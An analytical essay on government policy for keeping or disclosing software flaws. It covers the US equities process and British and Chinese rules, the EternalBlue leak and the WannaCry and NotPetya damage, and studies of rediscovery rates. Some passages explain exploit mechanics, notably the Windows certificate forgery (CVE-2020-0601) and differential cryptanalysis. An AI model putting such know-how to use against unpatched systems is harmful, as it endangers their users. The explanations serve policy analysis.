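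It could therefore take about two months for a product's maker to learn of a disputed flaw, even without an appeal. The charter sets no fixed deadline for agencies to submit a flaw for review, and its public text does not bar an agency from using the flaw while the others deliberate.

The board has ten members: the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, plus the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The NSA and Cyber Command belong to the Defense delegation, and the FBI to Justice's. Four of the ten seats therefore go to bodies with a strong interest in hacking, and the other six could outvote them. But the Treasury's representative may hesitate to challenge the NSA on how likely a rival is to find a flaw in a router.

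Under the charter, the board should favour disclosure unless the government has "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The board weighs four groups of criteria. The defensive criteria cover how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. The operational criteria cover the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations, and whether the government has alternatives. The other two groups cover the effects on relations with industry and with other countries if it became known that the government knew of the flaw.

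Disclosure can also hurt the public, because attackers can study a patch to work out what it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it. One of the defensive questions covers this risk, but the retention rule, V > w × p × L, leaves it out. In the earlier example, V was 10, p was 0.1 and L was 200, so the expected public loss from keeping the flaw secret was 20. Suppose the maker releases a patch, a tenth of users never install it, and attackers have an 80 percent chance of exploiting those users' machines. The expected loss after disclosure is then 0.8 × 0.1 × 200 = 16. Disclosure reduces the expected loss by only 4, which is less than V, so even an agency with w = 1 would keep the flaw secret. But the maker may well patch the flaw eventually anyway, and the same users will probably ignore the patch then, so retention may only postpone that part of the loss.

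The board can also choose something between full disclosure and full secrecy. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, publish advice that reduces the danger without revealing the flaw, or secretly warn American and allied government bodies. A secret warning might be sensible when a patch is impossible, but it also lets the government protect its own networks while a hospital stays exposed to the same flaw.

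If the government keeps a flaw secret, the board must reconsider that decision every year until the flaw becomes public or somebody fixes it. A flaw that seemed safe to keep secret could therefore go a year without another review, unless somebody raises it sooner.

The NSA runs the secretariat, which passes submissions to the other agencies, arranges the discussions, keeps the records and writes the annual report. The agency that probably submits many of the flaws therefore also administers their review, though this gives it no extra vote. The 2010 policy had at least placed this work in the NSA's defensive directorate, which the agency abolished as a separate body in 2016. The charter put the White House cybersecurity coordinator in charge of the whole process. The Trump administration eliminated that post in 2018, according to *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process*.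 The charter allows for an equivalent successor, so another official presumably took over.

### Flaws that never get a full review

Agencies find some flaws themselves, but they also buy them from companies and receive them from foreign partners, often on condition that they keep the details secret. The charter allows non-disclosure agreements and similar deals to restrict what the government discloses. Other exceptions are in a classified annex.

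The FBI showed how this could work before the charter existed. In 2016 it paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, then said the bureau would not submit the method for review because it had not bought the rights to the technical details. Without those details, the FBI could not tell Apple what the flaw was. But the FBI had agreed to that contract, and an agency that wants to avoid review has a reason to sign more like it.

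The exemption has a practical defence. A company that sells a flaw to the government usually hopes to sell it to other customers too, and a patch would make it worthless. If every purchase could end in disclosure, sellers would raise their prices or go elsewhere. An ally that wanted to keep using a flaw would likewise be less willing to share it. These concerns are better reasons to pay sellers more or consult the ally first than to skip the review, since the danger to the public is the same however the government got the flaw. A rule against buying flaws without the right to disclose them would close most of the gap left by the exemption, but the government would lose some sellers.

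Outsiders cannot tell how many flaws agencies exclude from review. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must tell the congressional intelligence committees each year how many flaws agencies submitted for review and how many they excluded, but both numbers are classified.

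### What the numbers leave out

The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws it reviewed, but that figure did not show how soon it disclosed them. Current and former officials told Reuters at the time that the agency often used flaws in its own attacks before reporting them. A flaw the NSA exploited for three years before reporting it would count towards the 91 percent, just like one it reported the next day. The remaining 9 percent included flaws that makers had fixed before the agency told them and flaws it kept secret for national security.

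Healey's estimate that the NSA held only dozens of zero-days is consistent with that claim. An agency that retains a few each year could accumulate dozens, because some flaws stay secret for years. But his estimate dates from 2016. It also leaves out flaws that makers have patched but many users have not, which are often just as useful to an attacker.

The only official annual count is for fiscal year 2023. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. The government had presumably decided at first to keep those 10, about a quarter of the total, secret. This is some evidence that the later reviews lead to disclosure, but it does not show whether the board changed its mind because the danger had grown or because the agencies no longer needed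 the flaws.

The appendix also omits how many flaws the government kept, and the rest of its contents are consistent with very different numbers. If the government disclosed 91 percent of new submissions, as the NSA once claimed to, then 29 disclosures would mean that it reviewed about 32 new flaws and kept three. If it disclosed half, it kept 29.

Congress also asked how many of the disclosed flaws had since been patched. ODNI answered that the number was "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. This is strange, since under the charter an agency that reports a flaw is expected to tell the secretariat if the maker is slow to fix it. According to Zero Day, ODNI should have produced public appendices going back to 2018 but had released only this one. No later count appears to be public.

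### Britain's Equities Process

GCHQ published its procedure in November 2018, a year after the American charter. The National Cyber Security Centre's *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process* said that "we do not disclose every vulnerability we find". Reviewers ask whether anyone can fix the flaw, how much the intelligence agencies need it, and how much danger it poses to Britain and its allies. They presume that disclosure is in the national interest, and keeping a flaw secret requires a "clear and overriding" national security benefit, according to IPCO. GCHQ must review each retained flaw within twelve months, as ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reported.

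These rules are close to the American ones, but the institutions differ. The NCSC's chief executive decides the hardest cases and also chairs a committee that checks whether the process is working. Treasury and Commerce have permanent seats on the American board, whereas other British departments send representatives to the Equity Board "as required". But Britain, unlike the United States, lets an independent judge's inspectors examine the process.

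After their first visits in 2019, IPCO's inspectors recommended that decisions refer explicitly to the NCSC's assessments of cyber risk whenever these were relevant to the danger of keeping a flaw, which suggests that some had not. They also wanted better ministerial oversight. The Foreign Secretary has a legal duty to consider the public interest in secure telecommunications, and the inspectors questioned how much of GCHQ's judgements he needed to see to do this. GCHQ was to send him its first annual report on the process. Britain has not published yearly counts of disclosed and retained flaws, so the public has to rely on the inspectors and on general claims about high disclosure rates.

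### China's two-day rule

Chinese regulations in force since September 2021 require a company that learns of a flaw in its own network product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a patch is available, and they may not give an unpublished one to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

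The ministry presents mandatory reporting as a way to get flaws fixed, and a central list could well help it warn Chinese companies. But in a 2023 Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how information from the ministry's database reaches the Ministry of State Security, a spy agency that also hacks foreign targets. Microsoft said in 2022 that a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese state hackers probably reflected the new rule. The timing fits, but Microsoft could not show that any particular exploit came from a mandatory report.

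The American and British procedures deal with flaws the government already has, while the Chinese rule gives the government flaws that others have found. The maker knows about these flaws, so Chinese hackers may have only weeks to use one before a patch arrives. But they get a steady supply without having to find or buy each one. The rule also affects American decisions, because if a Chinese company discovers a flaw in its product that the NSA has been keeping secret, Chinese officials should hear of it within two days. For products made in China, p is therefore higher than it would be if companies fixed flaws quietly.

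### Does the American process restrain the agencies?

People who have worked in offence often treat the VEP as a real burden. Aitel and Tait probably would not have campaigned against it if it only approved what the NSA already wanted. The agency also seems to disclose more than it used to. Hathaway remembered disclosure as rare, while the NSA's later figure was 91 percent. These accounts do not measure the same thing, but they fit the critics' prediction that disclosure would rise once other departments had a say.

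Yet the NSA has its own reasons to disclose some flaws. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, recall that the agency's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendors. A process that disclosed only those flaws would have a high disclosure rate without ever overruling anyone. A case in which the NSA wanted to keep a valuable flaw secret and was overruled would be evidence of real restraint, but no such case is public. Such cases may still exist, because the government would probably classify them.

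The rules are weakest for the flaws an agency most wants to keep. An agency can delay submitting a flaw for review, buy one under an agreement that restricts disclosure, or appeal if it loses the vote. The published rules set no penalty for breaking them and provide for no independent inspector. The process probably does make officials justify keeping ordinary flaws, and some must find that they cannot. But there is little public evidence that the process does more than record the agency's preference when it considers the few flaws the agency values most.

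Proposals for reform mostly address these gaps. Kenway and Garcia (2021), in *To Patch or Not to Patch*, found that the process lacked accountability, transparency and public trust. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, lists demands to add private-sector members, agree on common standards for assessing flaws, limit agencies to keeping a flaw secret for a shorter time, and review flaws more often. Private-sector members would know more than most officials about how widely customers use a product and how quickly they install patches. But some would have conflicts of interest, because they would work for companies whose products were under discussion or for those companies' competitors.

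The process also faces many more flaws than before. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the year's publicly disclosed flaws had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. AI systems are finding many of them. The VEP handles only flaws that the government has and the public does not, but a board that meets monthly could not examine even a small fraction of that number one by one. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects flaws from government and industry and coordinates repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Both omissions matter because a central list of unpatched flaws would be as useful to the NSA's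 hackers as to its defenders. Healey and Daniel argued in September that the large number of flaws found by AI requires changes to the VEP itself.

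## What retained flaws have cost the public

The costliest known retained flaw is the one exploited by EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years. The Shadow Brokers, the group that had offered stolen NSA tools for sale in 2016, published EternalBlue in April 2017. Within three months, other governments' hackers had used it in two attacks that together cost billions of dollars.

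### How EternalBlue escaped

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. According to Wikipedia, an attacker could run any program on a vulnerable machine by sending it specially crafted data.

The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, reprinted from The Washington Post, quotes former NSA employees who knew the tool. Early versions crashed target computers so often that staff called it "EternalBlueScreen". Hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target, and some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft. One former employee said that a target who discovered the tool could have turned it on the United States and left "the entire Department of Defense" vulnerable.

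If the incentive argument is right, an agency should take special care with flaws that endanger its own military's networks, yet the NSA kept this one. Either it thought the flaw was very unlikely to get out, or it wanted the intelligence enough to put its own side's systems at risk.

In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers published their first batch of NSA tools, which did not include EternalBlue. The Obama administration decided that the NSA should warn the makers of the affected products, since the tools had already lost much of their intelligence value. That summer, investigators discovered that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had allegedly taken home almost all of the agency's hacking tools. Former officials said the Shadow Brokers' tools were identical to his, but the public still does not know how the group got them.

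The NSA warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen its EternalBlue exploit. It is unclear how long the agency waited to do so. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. A novice could use the finished exploit, whereas attackers who knew only the flaw would have needed weeks of skilled work to build one.

*Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (Gaudion, 2024) points out that the US government has never acknowledged making or using EternalBlue. The account of its use therefore relies on unnamed former officials, although Microsoft and other companies have also concluded that the tool came from the NSA.

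### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry, ransomware that struck on 12 May 2017, encrypted victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them. Its makers had combined EternalBlue with code that spread the ransomware from one machine to the next. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reported more than 200,000 infected computers in at least 100 countries, while SC Magazine put the number above 300,000. That evening, a security researcher found and activated a "kill-switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking more devices.

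WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, although the NHS was not a particular target. The attack locked 34 of these trusts out of their devices. The other 46 reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their own email and other systems as a precaution. The attack also infected 595 GP practices. Officials estimated that the NHS cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. In 2018 the Department of Health estimated the cost at about £92 million, most of it for restoring computer systems after the attack.

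NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data, and it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017) linked the attack to EternalBlue the same day. Tom Bossert, then the White House homeland security adviser, later put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and its allies blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

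### How much of the damage came from secrecy

Security experts told Fortune (2017) that the Shadow Brokers and the people who had not installed the patch were more directly responsible for WannaCry than the NSA was. The British audit contains much evidence for their view. The patch had been available for two months, and NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent critical alerts in March and April telling trusts to install it. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so they needed only an ordinary update. Trusts could also have protected unpatched machines by managing their firewalls properly. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected cyber security at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

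But those trusts had only two months to install the fix because the NSA had kept the flaw secret. If the agency had told Microsoft in 2012, the trusts would have had five years, and many would have received the fix when they replaced old computers. Microsoft was still issuing free patches for Windows XP in 2012, so the older machines would have been covered too. Slow patching is so common that an agency should expect it when deciding whether to keep a flaw.

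The warning was also quiet. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the NSA had done its part by telling Microsoft, but complained that no senior official had told the world how serious the flaw was, though the Department of Homeland Security ran what one of its officials called an "aggressive awareness campaign" for industry. To explain publicly why this patch mattered so much, an official would have had to hint at what the NSA had lost.

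Ledgett's argument that the attackers would have used other tools is partly right. Hospitals with weak security were going to suffer ransomware attacks even without EternalBlue. In October 2016, months before anyone published it, ransomware forced one English trust, Northern Lincolnshire and Goole, to cancel 2,800 appointments. But WannaCry disrupted 80 trusts within days because it could spread without anybody opening an attachment, which few tools available to criminals could do.

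His argument is stronger for NotPetya. The attackers got in through a corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software, and NotPetya could spread even to patched computers by using passwords it stole from infected machines. It would probably have done serious damage without any NSA tool. So only part of the $10 billion is attributable to the NSA, and nobody has published a credible estimate of how much.

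### How often others find the same flaw

Outsiders can learn of a flaw that an agency has kept secret through rediscovery, when they find it independently, or through leakage, when somebody steals, sells or publishes what the agency knows, as happened with EternalBlue. Officials who judge whether a flaw is safe to keep have tended to ask about rediscovery, which is easier to measure than leakage.

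Researchers cannot examine the NSA's own collection, so they have used substitutes. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study from the think tank RAND, examined 207 exploits and the flaws behind them, dating from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private research group, which RAND called Busby and treated as a stand-in for a government's hackers. At the end of each year in the period, RAND counted how many of Busby's secret flaws other people had found and made public, then removed those and carried the rest, plus any new finds, into the next year. In the median year, others had exposed 5.7 percent. The figure was 0.87 percent with 90-day intervals and 40 percent with a single 14-year interval.

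The flaws also stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after Busby discovered them. A quarter became public in less than about 18 months, while another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. An executive at Exodus, a company that sells exploits, disputed that average and told Motherboard it was closer to one year (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

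RAND's two main figures are hard to reconcile. If secret flaws became public at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13.5 percent became public each year, more than twice the reported 5.7 percent. Some of the gap may come from flaws that became public for reasons other than rediscovery, since the study's categories include flaws that Busby itself "killed". The 5.7 percent is also a median, which gives little weight to unusually bad years. Quoting it alone may therefore understate how quickly secret flaws become public.

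The study also measured only rediscoveries that became public. If Chinese intelligence had found one of Busby's flaws and quietly used it, RAND would have counted the flaw as still secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that critics of retention worry most about this kind of rediscovery.

A few months later, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) published a much higher estimate in *Taking Stock*. They looked for flaws that two different parties had reported to the same software maker, and concluded that people independently find 15 to 20 percent of flaws at least twice within a year. They also suggested that rediscovered US government secrets might account for up to a third of the zero-days that defenders detected in use each year.

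Aitel, who had argued against disclosure by default, examined the 468 reports that had been counted as duplicates for Google's Chrome browser. He reported in CyberSecPolitics (2017) that most came from Google's automated testing system, which had logged the same crash repeatedly. He counted only about 45 real duplicates, which made the duplicate rate for Chrome 1.3 percent. He added that penetration testers, who break into clients' systems to find weaknesses, would accept a rate of 5 percent a year but would think something was wrong with a figure of 20 percent.

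Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted the mistake and withdrew the claim about government secrets, which they called "at best, a thought experiment". The team then checked the Chrome reports by hand, and in October 2017 Herr and colleagues published new results for 2,679 flaws:

| Software | Serious flaws | Found at least twice | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
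| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a rediscovery. Herr and colleagues included cases in which Google's testing system and an outsider found the same flaw, reasoning that an attacker could run similar tests. This is reasonable, although flaws that automated tests can find are probably not the ones a spy agency prizes most. Their method also misses some rediscoveries, because people rarely report a flaw that already has a patch. They also could not count Heartbleed, because OpenSSL's records credit only one of its two finders.

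Neither collection closely matches the NSA's. Busby chose flaws for use in attacks, as an agency would, but RAND has not released the data, so nobody can check it. Herr and colleagues published their data, but it covers browsers and phones, which attract many bug hunters, often seeking rewards. The Shadow Brokers' leak offers a small direct test. Someone else had already used one of five serious flaws in it to carry out attacks. That is 20 percent, but five flaws are far too few to support a conclusion.

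### What the rates mean over several years

If the chance of rediscovery is r each year, the chance that somebody finds the flaw within n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for about five years, over which the competing estimates give very different results:

| Yearly rate | Source | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | CyberSecPolitics, for Chrome | 6% |
| 5.7% | Ablon | 25% |
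| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | 49% |
| 15% | Herr and colleagues, low end of first estimate | 56% |

Even at RAND's rate, a flaw that looks safe for one year has a one in four chance of being found by somebody else within five. The formula assumes a constant yearly risk, which may be too pessimistic for the higher rates. In the Chrome and Android records, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. But those records mostly stop once a patch appears, so they provide little evidence about flaws that stay open for years.

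The dispute could change whether an agency discloses a flaw. Under the retention rule, V > w × p × L, an agency might weigh a flaw with an intelligence value (V) of 15 against a possible public loss (L) of 200. If it gives the public's loss full weight (w = 1), it would keep the flaw secret when p is 5.7 percent, because the expected loss is 11.4. It would disclose the flaw when p is 12.7 percent, because the expected loss is 25.4.

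Both calculations leave out theft, which is how EternalBlue got out.

### Other leaks

In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a large set of files about the CIA's hacking tools. A court convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of leaking them, and in 2024 he received 40 years in prison for this and other crimes. An internal CIA review found that the agency might never have noticed the theft if the thief had secretly given the files to a foreign state. The number of published leaks is therefore only a minimum for the number of thefts.

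An agency can also reveal a tool by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used versions of some NSA tools in attacks in 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers released them. Symantec thought the group might have observed an NSA attack and copied the tools from it. The former NSA employee had feared something similar would happen with EternalBlue.

Companies that build exploits for governments can leak them too. According to Uren (2025), Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, and had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. Over three years he stole eight exploit components that Trenchant was supposed to sell only to the United States and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker that publicly offers exploits to customers including the Russian government. Williams pleaded guilty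 in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. They put the contractor's loss at $35 million but identified no victims among the public.

Martin, Schulte and Williams all had authorised access, so the difficulty of finding a flaw did not protect it from them. To estimate p in the retention rule, an agency would have to add up the risk from every employee, contractor and ally who knows about the flaw.

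### Whether AI has raised the rate

AI systems now find flaws much faster than people did when RAND and Herr's team collected their data. Mozilla said in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had helped it identify 271 flaws for a single Firefox release, according to a newsletter by the security researcher known as the grugq. Herr's team had found 472 serious flaws in five years of Firefox's long-support releases. The comparison is rough because Mozilla's total may include minor flaws. Sceptics who went through the fixes also thought the number overstated the model's achievement.

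No study published so far appears to measure whether rediscovery has become more common. The nearest evidence is on how often attackers exploit flaws found with AI's help. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck had identified 1,061 such flaws in the first half of 2026, and that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all flaws. These figures cover only disclosed flaws and cannot show how many of them an intelligence agency already knew about. The main AI bug-hunting programmes also started only in April and May.

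Outsiders are probably rediscovering the flaws that agencies keep secret more often than before. Two teams that run similar AI models on the same code are likely to find many of the same flaws, and Microsoft's monthly fixes jumped from a record 206 in June to 622 in July. Some of those patches must have closed holes that governments were using. A secret flaw therefore stays useful for less time than it used to, so an agency gives up less by disclosing it.

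### What the secrecy bought

The public case for keeping EternalBlue consists of a few remarks. One former NSA employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and another said using it "was like fishing with dynamite". Neither named a plot it stopped or a war it shortened. Such results may well exist, because an agency would not readily reveal them, but nobody outside the agency can weigh them against cancelled hospital operations.

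Spending gives a rough idea of how much governments value exploits. Leaked documents show that the NSA paid $25 million for zero-days in 2013, according to The Century Foundation. RAND later estimated that one US programme would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working, or roughly $5 million to $15 million a year for each.

Suppose a retained flaw has a 5.7 percent chance of escaping each year, and one escape in a hundred causes $10 billion of damage, as NotPetya did. The expected loss is 0.057 × 0.01 × $10 billion, or $5.7 million a year, about the low end of what a weapon costs to maintain. If one escape in ten is that damaging, the expected loss is $57 million a year. Governments presumably expect a weapon to be worth more than it costs, so keeping the flaw might be defensible in the first case but would be much harder to defend in the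 second. The available evidence is too limited to determine which rate is closer to the truth, because the public never learns that most escaped flaws were once government secrets.

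## When agencies strengthened public security

The NSA and GCHQ have repeatedly helped fix weaknesses in encryption and software that the public uses, including some that would have been valuable for spying. The earliest well-known case, the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of the 1970s, is also the most ambiguous, because the NSA helped strengthen the cipher against one kind of attack but also helped weaken it against another.

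### The hardened tables in DES

IBM designed DES around 1974, when the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) wanted a cipher for unclassified government data. The bureau asked the NSA to evaluate the design. DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, putting each through 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of the key, then looks up the result in eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. IBM changed the tables during the evaluation and would not fully explain how it had chosen them, so critics suspected a backdoor.

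The likely reason for the changes became clear when *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) described a new kind of attack. The attack starts with two messages that differ in a few known bits. Mixing in the key flips the same positions in both messages, so the difference stays the same. For example, 1010 and 1001 differ in their last two bits. A key of 0110 turns them into 1100 and 1111, which still differ only in the last two bits. The attacker can therefore follow the difference without knowing the key.

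The S-boxes are meant to make that difference unpredictable. If an S-box turns one input difference into a particular output difference too often, an attacker can guess how the difference will travel through the rounds. Encrypted messages that differ as predicted then reveal information about the key. Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, but they did not yet have an attack on the full 16 rounds that was faster than trying every key.

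In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Coppersmith confirmed that this was deliberate. He had worked on the S-boxes at IBM, where the team knew about the attack by 1974. The team chose S-boxes for which even the attacker's best path would hold over two rounds only about once in 234 tries. The attacker needs it to hold over twelve rounds, which happens about once in 234⁶, or 160 trillion, tries. The attacker would have to get the victim's machine to encrypt that many chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

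Accounts differ on how much of this work the NSA did. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in its *Unclassified Summary* (1978) that the agency had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and had not tampered with the design. But the NSA's Dickie George said in a 2011 talk that "we had to change the S-boxes", according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, IBM's chief designer said he had changed them to meet a security requirement he had not known about before. Whoever did the work, the NSA let a public standard protect against an attack that the agency could have used, and this kind of evidence should count most against the critics.

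However, the agency kept the attack secret. After talks with the NSA, IBM decided not to publish its design rules, because the rules would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers and ended the United States' lead in the field. People who relied on other ciphers therefore lacked the protection that DES users had. Researchers later used the same ideas to break versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

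### The shortened key

An attacker who has no shortcut can still try every possible key. The NSA wanted DES to have a 48-bit key instead of IBM's 64-bit key. The NSA and IBM compromised on 56 bits, which allowed only 1/256 as many keys as 64 bits.

Most experts at a 1976 workshop thought that a machine to search all the keys would cost $10 million to $12 million and need between six months and ten years to finish. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) built one for less than $250,000. It tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of them. An average search would have taken nearly five days. On the same machine, the average search would have taken more than three years for a 64-bit key and less than half an hour for the 48-bit key that the NSA preferred.

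Together, the hardened tables and the short key look a lot like a "nobody but us" design. A good mathematician in any country might have found a shortcut through weak tables, but in the 1970s few organisations other than the NSA could have paid for a machine to try every key. It is not publicly known whether the agency built one.

George gave a more innocent account. American banks and the government were going to use DES, so it "had to be as good as advertised", and nobody expected it to last as long as it did. The Senate committee found that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years. NSA officials had disagreed about whether to help with the standard, and those in favour argued that protecting American communications mattered more in the long run than reading an enemy's. This may explain why the agency accepted 56 bits, but it doesn't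 explain why it asked for 48. DES was still a federal standard 23 years after its adoption, and the financial industry still depended on it.

### From SHA-0 to SHA-1

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of bits, its fingerprint. A digital signature is usually computed from the fingerprint instead of the whole message. Anyone who can create two contracts with the same fingerprint, one of them harmless, can therefore get somebody to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the other.

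In May 1993 NIST adopted SHA-0, a hash function designed by the NSA. NIST later announced that government mathematicians had found a "minor flaw" in it. The NSA did not explain the flaw, but the corrected version, SHA-1, came out in 1995 and added only one step, which shifts some of the bits by one place.

In 1998, outside researchers published an attack on SHA-0 that found matching fingerprints faster than trial and error. The attack did not work against SHA-1, so the correction had made a real difference. That change came three years before the public knew of any attack. There is no evidence that the NSA exploited the flaw first.

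The NSA probably gave up little by fixing SHA-0, because a weak hash function can help someone forge signatures but does not let an eavesdropper read encrypted messages. Still, the agency treated Dual EC very differently. It designed that standard too, and also learned of a problem with it, but wanted to keep the suspect points.

### BlueKeep

GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave up something more valuable in 2019 when it privately told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. An attacker could take over a machine without logging in or getting anyone to click on anything. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-013* (2019) warned that malware could therefore spread by itself between computers. BlueKeep affected older versions of Windows, including Windows 7, which ran on most of the NHS devices that WannaCry infected.

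Microsoft released a patch for BlueKeep on 14 May 2019. The NCSC said nobody was exploiting the flaw at the time, according to CWCS's *Everything you need to know about the BlueKeep vulnerability*. It is not publicly known when the NCSC found the flaw or whether GCHQ had used it. In June the NSA also issued a warning because potentially millions of machines still lacked the patch, according to CISA's *NSA Releases Advisory on BlueKeep Vulnerability* (2019).

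The first known attacks came in November, nearly six months after disclosure, and installed software that mined cryptocurrency (Tenable's *CVE-2019-0708*). WannaCry had struck only two months after its patch, partly because its makers had a finished NSA exploit, which became public a month after the patch. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found that the November attackers had based their code on a BlueKeep exploit that researchers published only in September, nearly four months after the patch. An agency that reports a flaw before anyone steals its tools gives the public that extra time.

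### The Windows certificate flaw

On 14 January 2020 Microsoft patched a flaw (CVE-2020-0601) that the NSA had found in Windows 10 and recent server versions. It affected how Windows checked certificates, which are digital documents used to verify the identity of a website or a program's maker. Some certificates contain a public key Q, which the owner makes by multiplying a standard point G on an elliptic curve by a secret number. Windows recognised trusted certificates by Q but did not check that G was the standard point. A forger could therefore copy Q and use it as G too, which makes the secret number 1. Windows would then accept the forger's signatures, so malware could pass as a program from a trusted company.

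The NSA put this flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, according to ASIS International's *Prioritizing a Patch* (2020). Civilian federal agencies had ten business days to install the fix. Parts of the US military and some other important customers reportedly received the fix early, under confidentiality agreements (Tenable's *CVE-2020-0601*). Everyone else had little time to install it, because someone demonstrated the attack within a day of the announcement.

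Anne Neuberger, who ran the NSA's new Cybersecurity Directorate, said that the agency had found the flaw through its own security research, but she would not say how long ago. CyberScoop reported that the NSA had chosen to disclose it instead of using it for intelligence. Microsoft had seen no attacks, but that doesn't rule out earlier use by the NSA, which would have tried to avoid leaving traces. In *Critical Windows Vulnerability Discovered by NSA*, Schneier was inclined to believe the agency, but advised readers to assume that it was using the flaw.

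A commenter on that post, Vesselin Bontchev, called the flaw "very much useless to the NSA" and the announcement largely a publicity campaign. He pointed out that forged certificates would not have worked on other operating systems and could not have delivered a fake Windows update. These are good reasons to think the flaw was useless for mass surveillance, but they matter less for a targeted operation, in which a spy may need to fool only one Windows 10 computer.

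### The Exchange Server reports

Many organisations run their own email on Microsoft's Exchange Server. In March 2021 Microsoft announced that it had found four zero-day exploits for it. On 13 April it patched four more critical flaws, all of which the NSA had discovered, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Alerted Microsoft to New Exchange Server Vulnerabilities*. These four flaws probably had considerable offensive value, because they let an attacker run programs on the server, and the attacker might then read an entire ministry's mail.

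The NSA said that it had "recently discovered" the Exchange flaws and had started the disclosure process once it found them (FCW's *Microsoft patches new Exchange CVEs, credits NSA with discovery* (2021)). It gave no dates, but this is more than either agency said about the timing of the other two Microsoft cases. Microsoft knew of no attacks that used the flaws. It had also found at least two of them itself (Route Fifty's *NSA spots new Exchange CVEs, Microsoft issues patches* (2021)), so they would not have stayed useful to the NSA for long.

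### Tools and direct help

The NSA has also given away security software. In 2000 it released SELinux, a set of changes to the Linux operating system that restricts what each program may do. If an intruder takes over a web server program, for example, SELinux can stop it from reading the machine's other files. Linux's developers adopted it in 2003, and Android phones now use it. Anyone can read the code, so users don't have to trust the NSA's motives. SELinux also makes some of the agency's own hacking harder.

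Ghidra, which the NSA used for years before releasing it publicly in 2019, turns a compiled program back into something close to readable source code. Defenders use it to work out what malware does, and attackers can use it to look for flaws. The agency gave up little by releasing it, because similar tools already existed and the release didn't make anyone's systems harder to break into.

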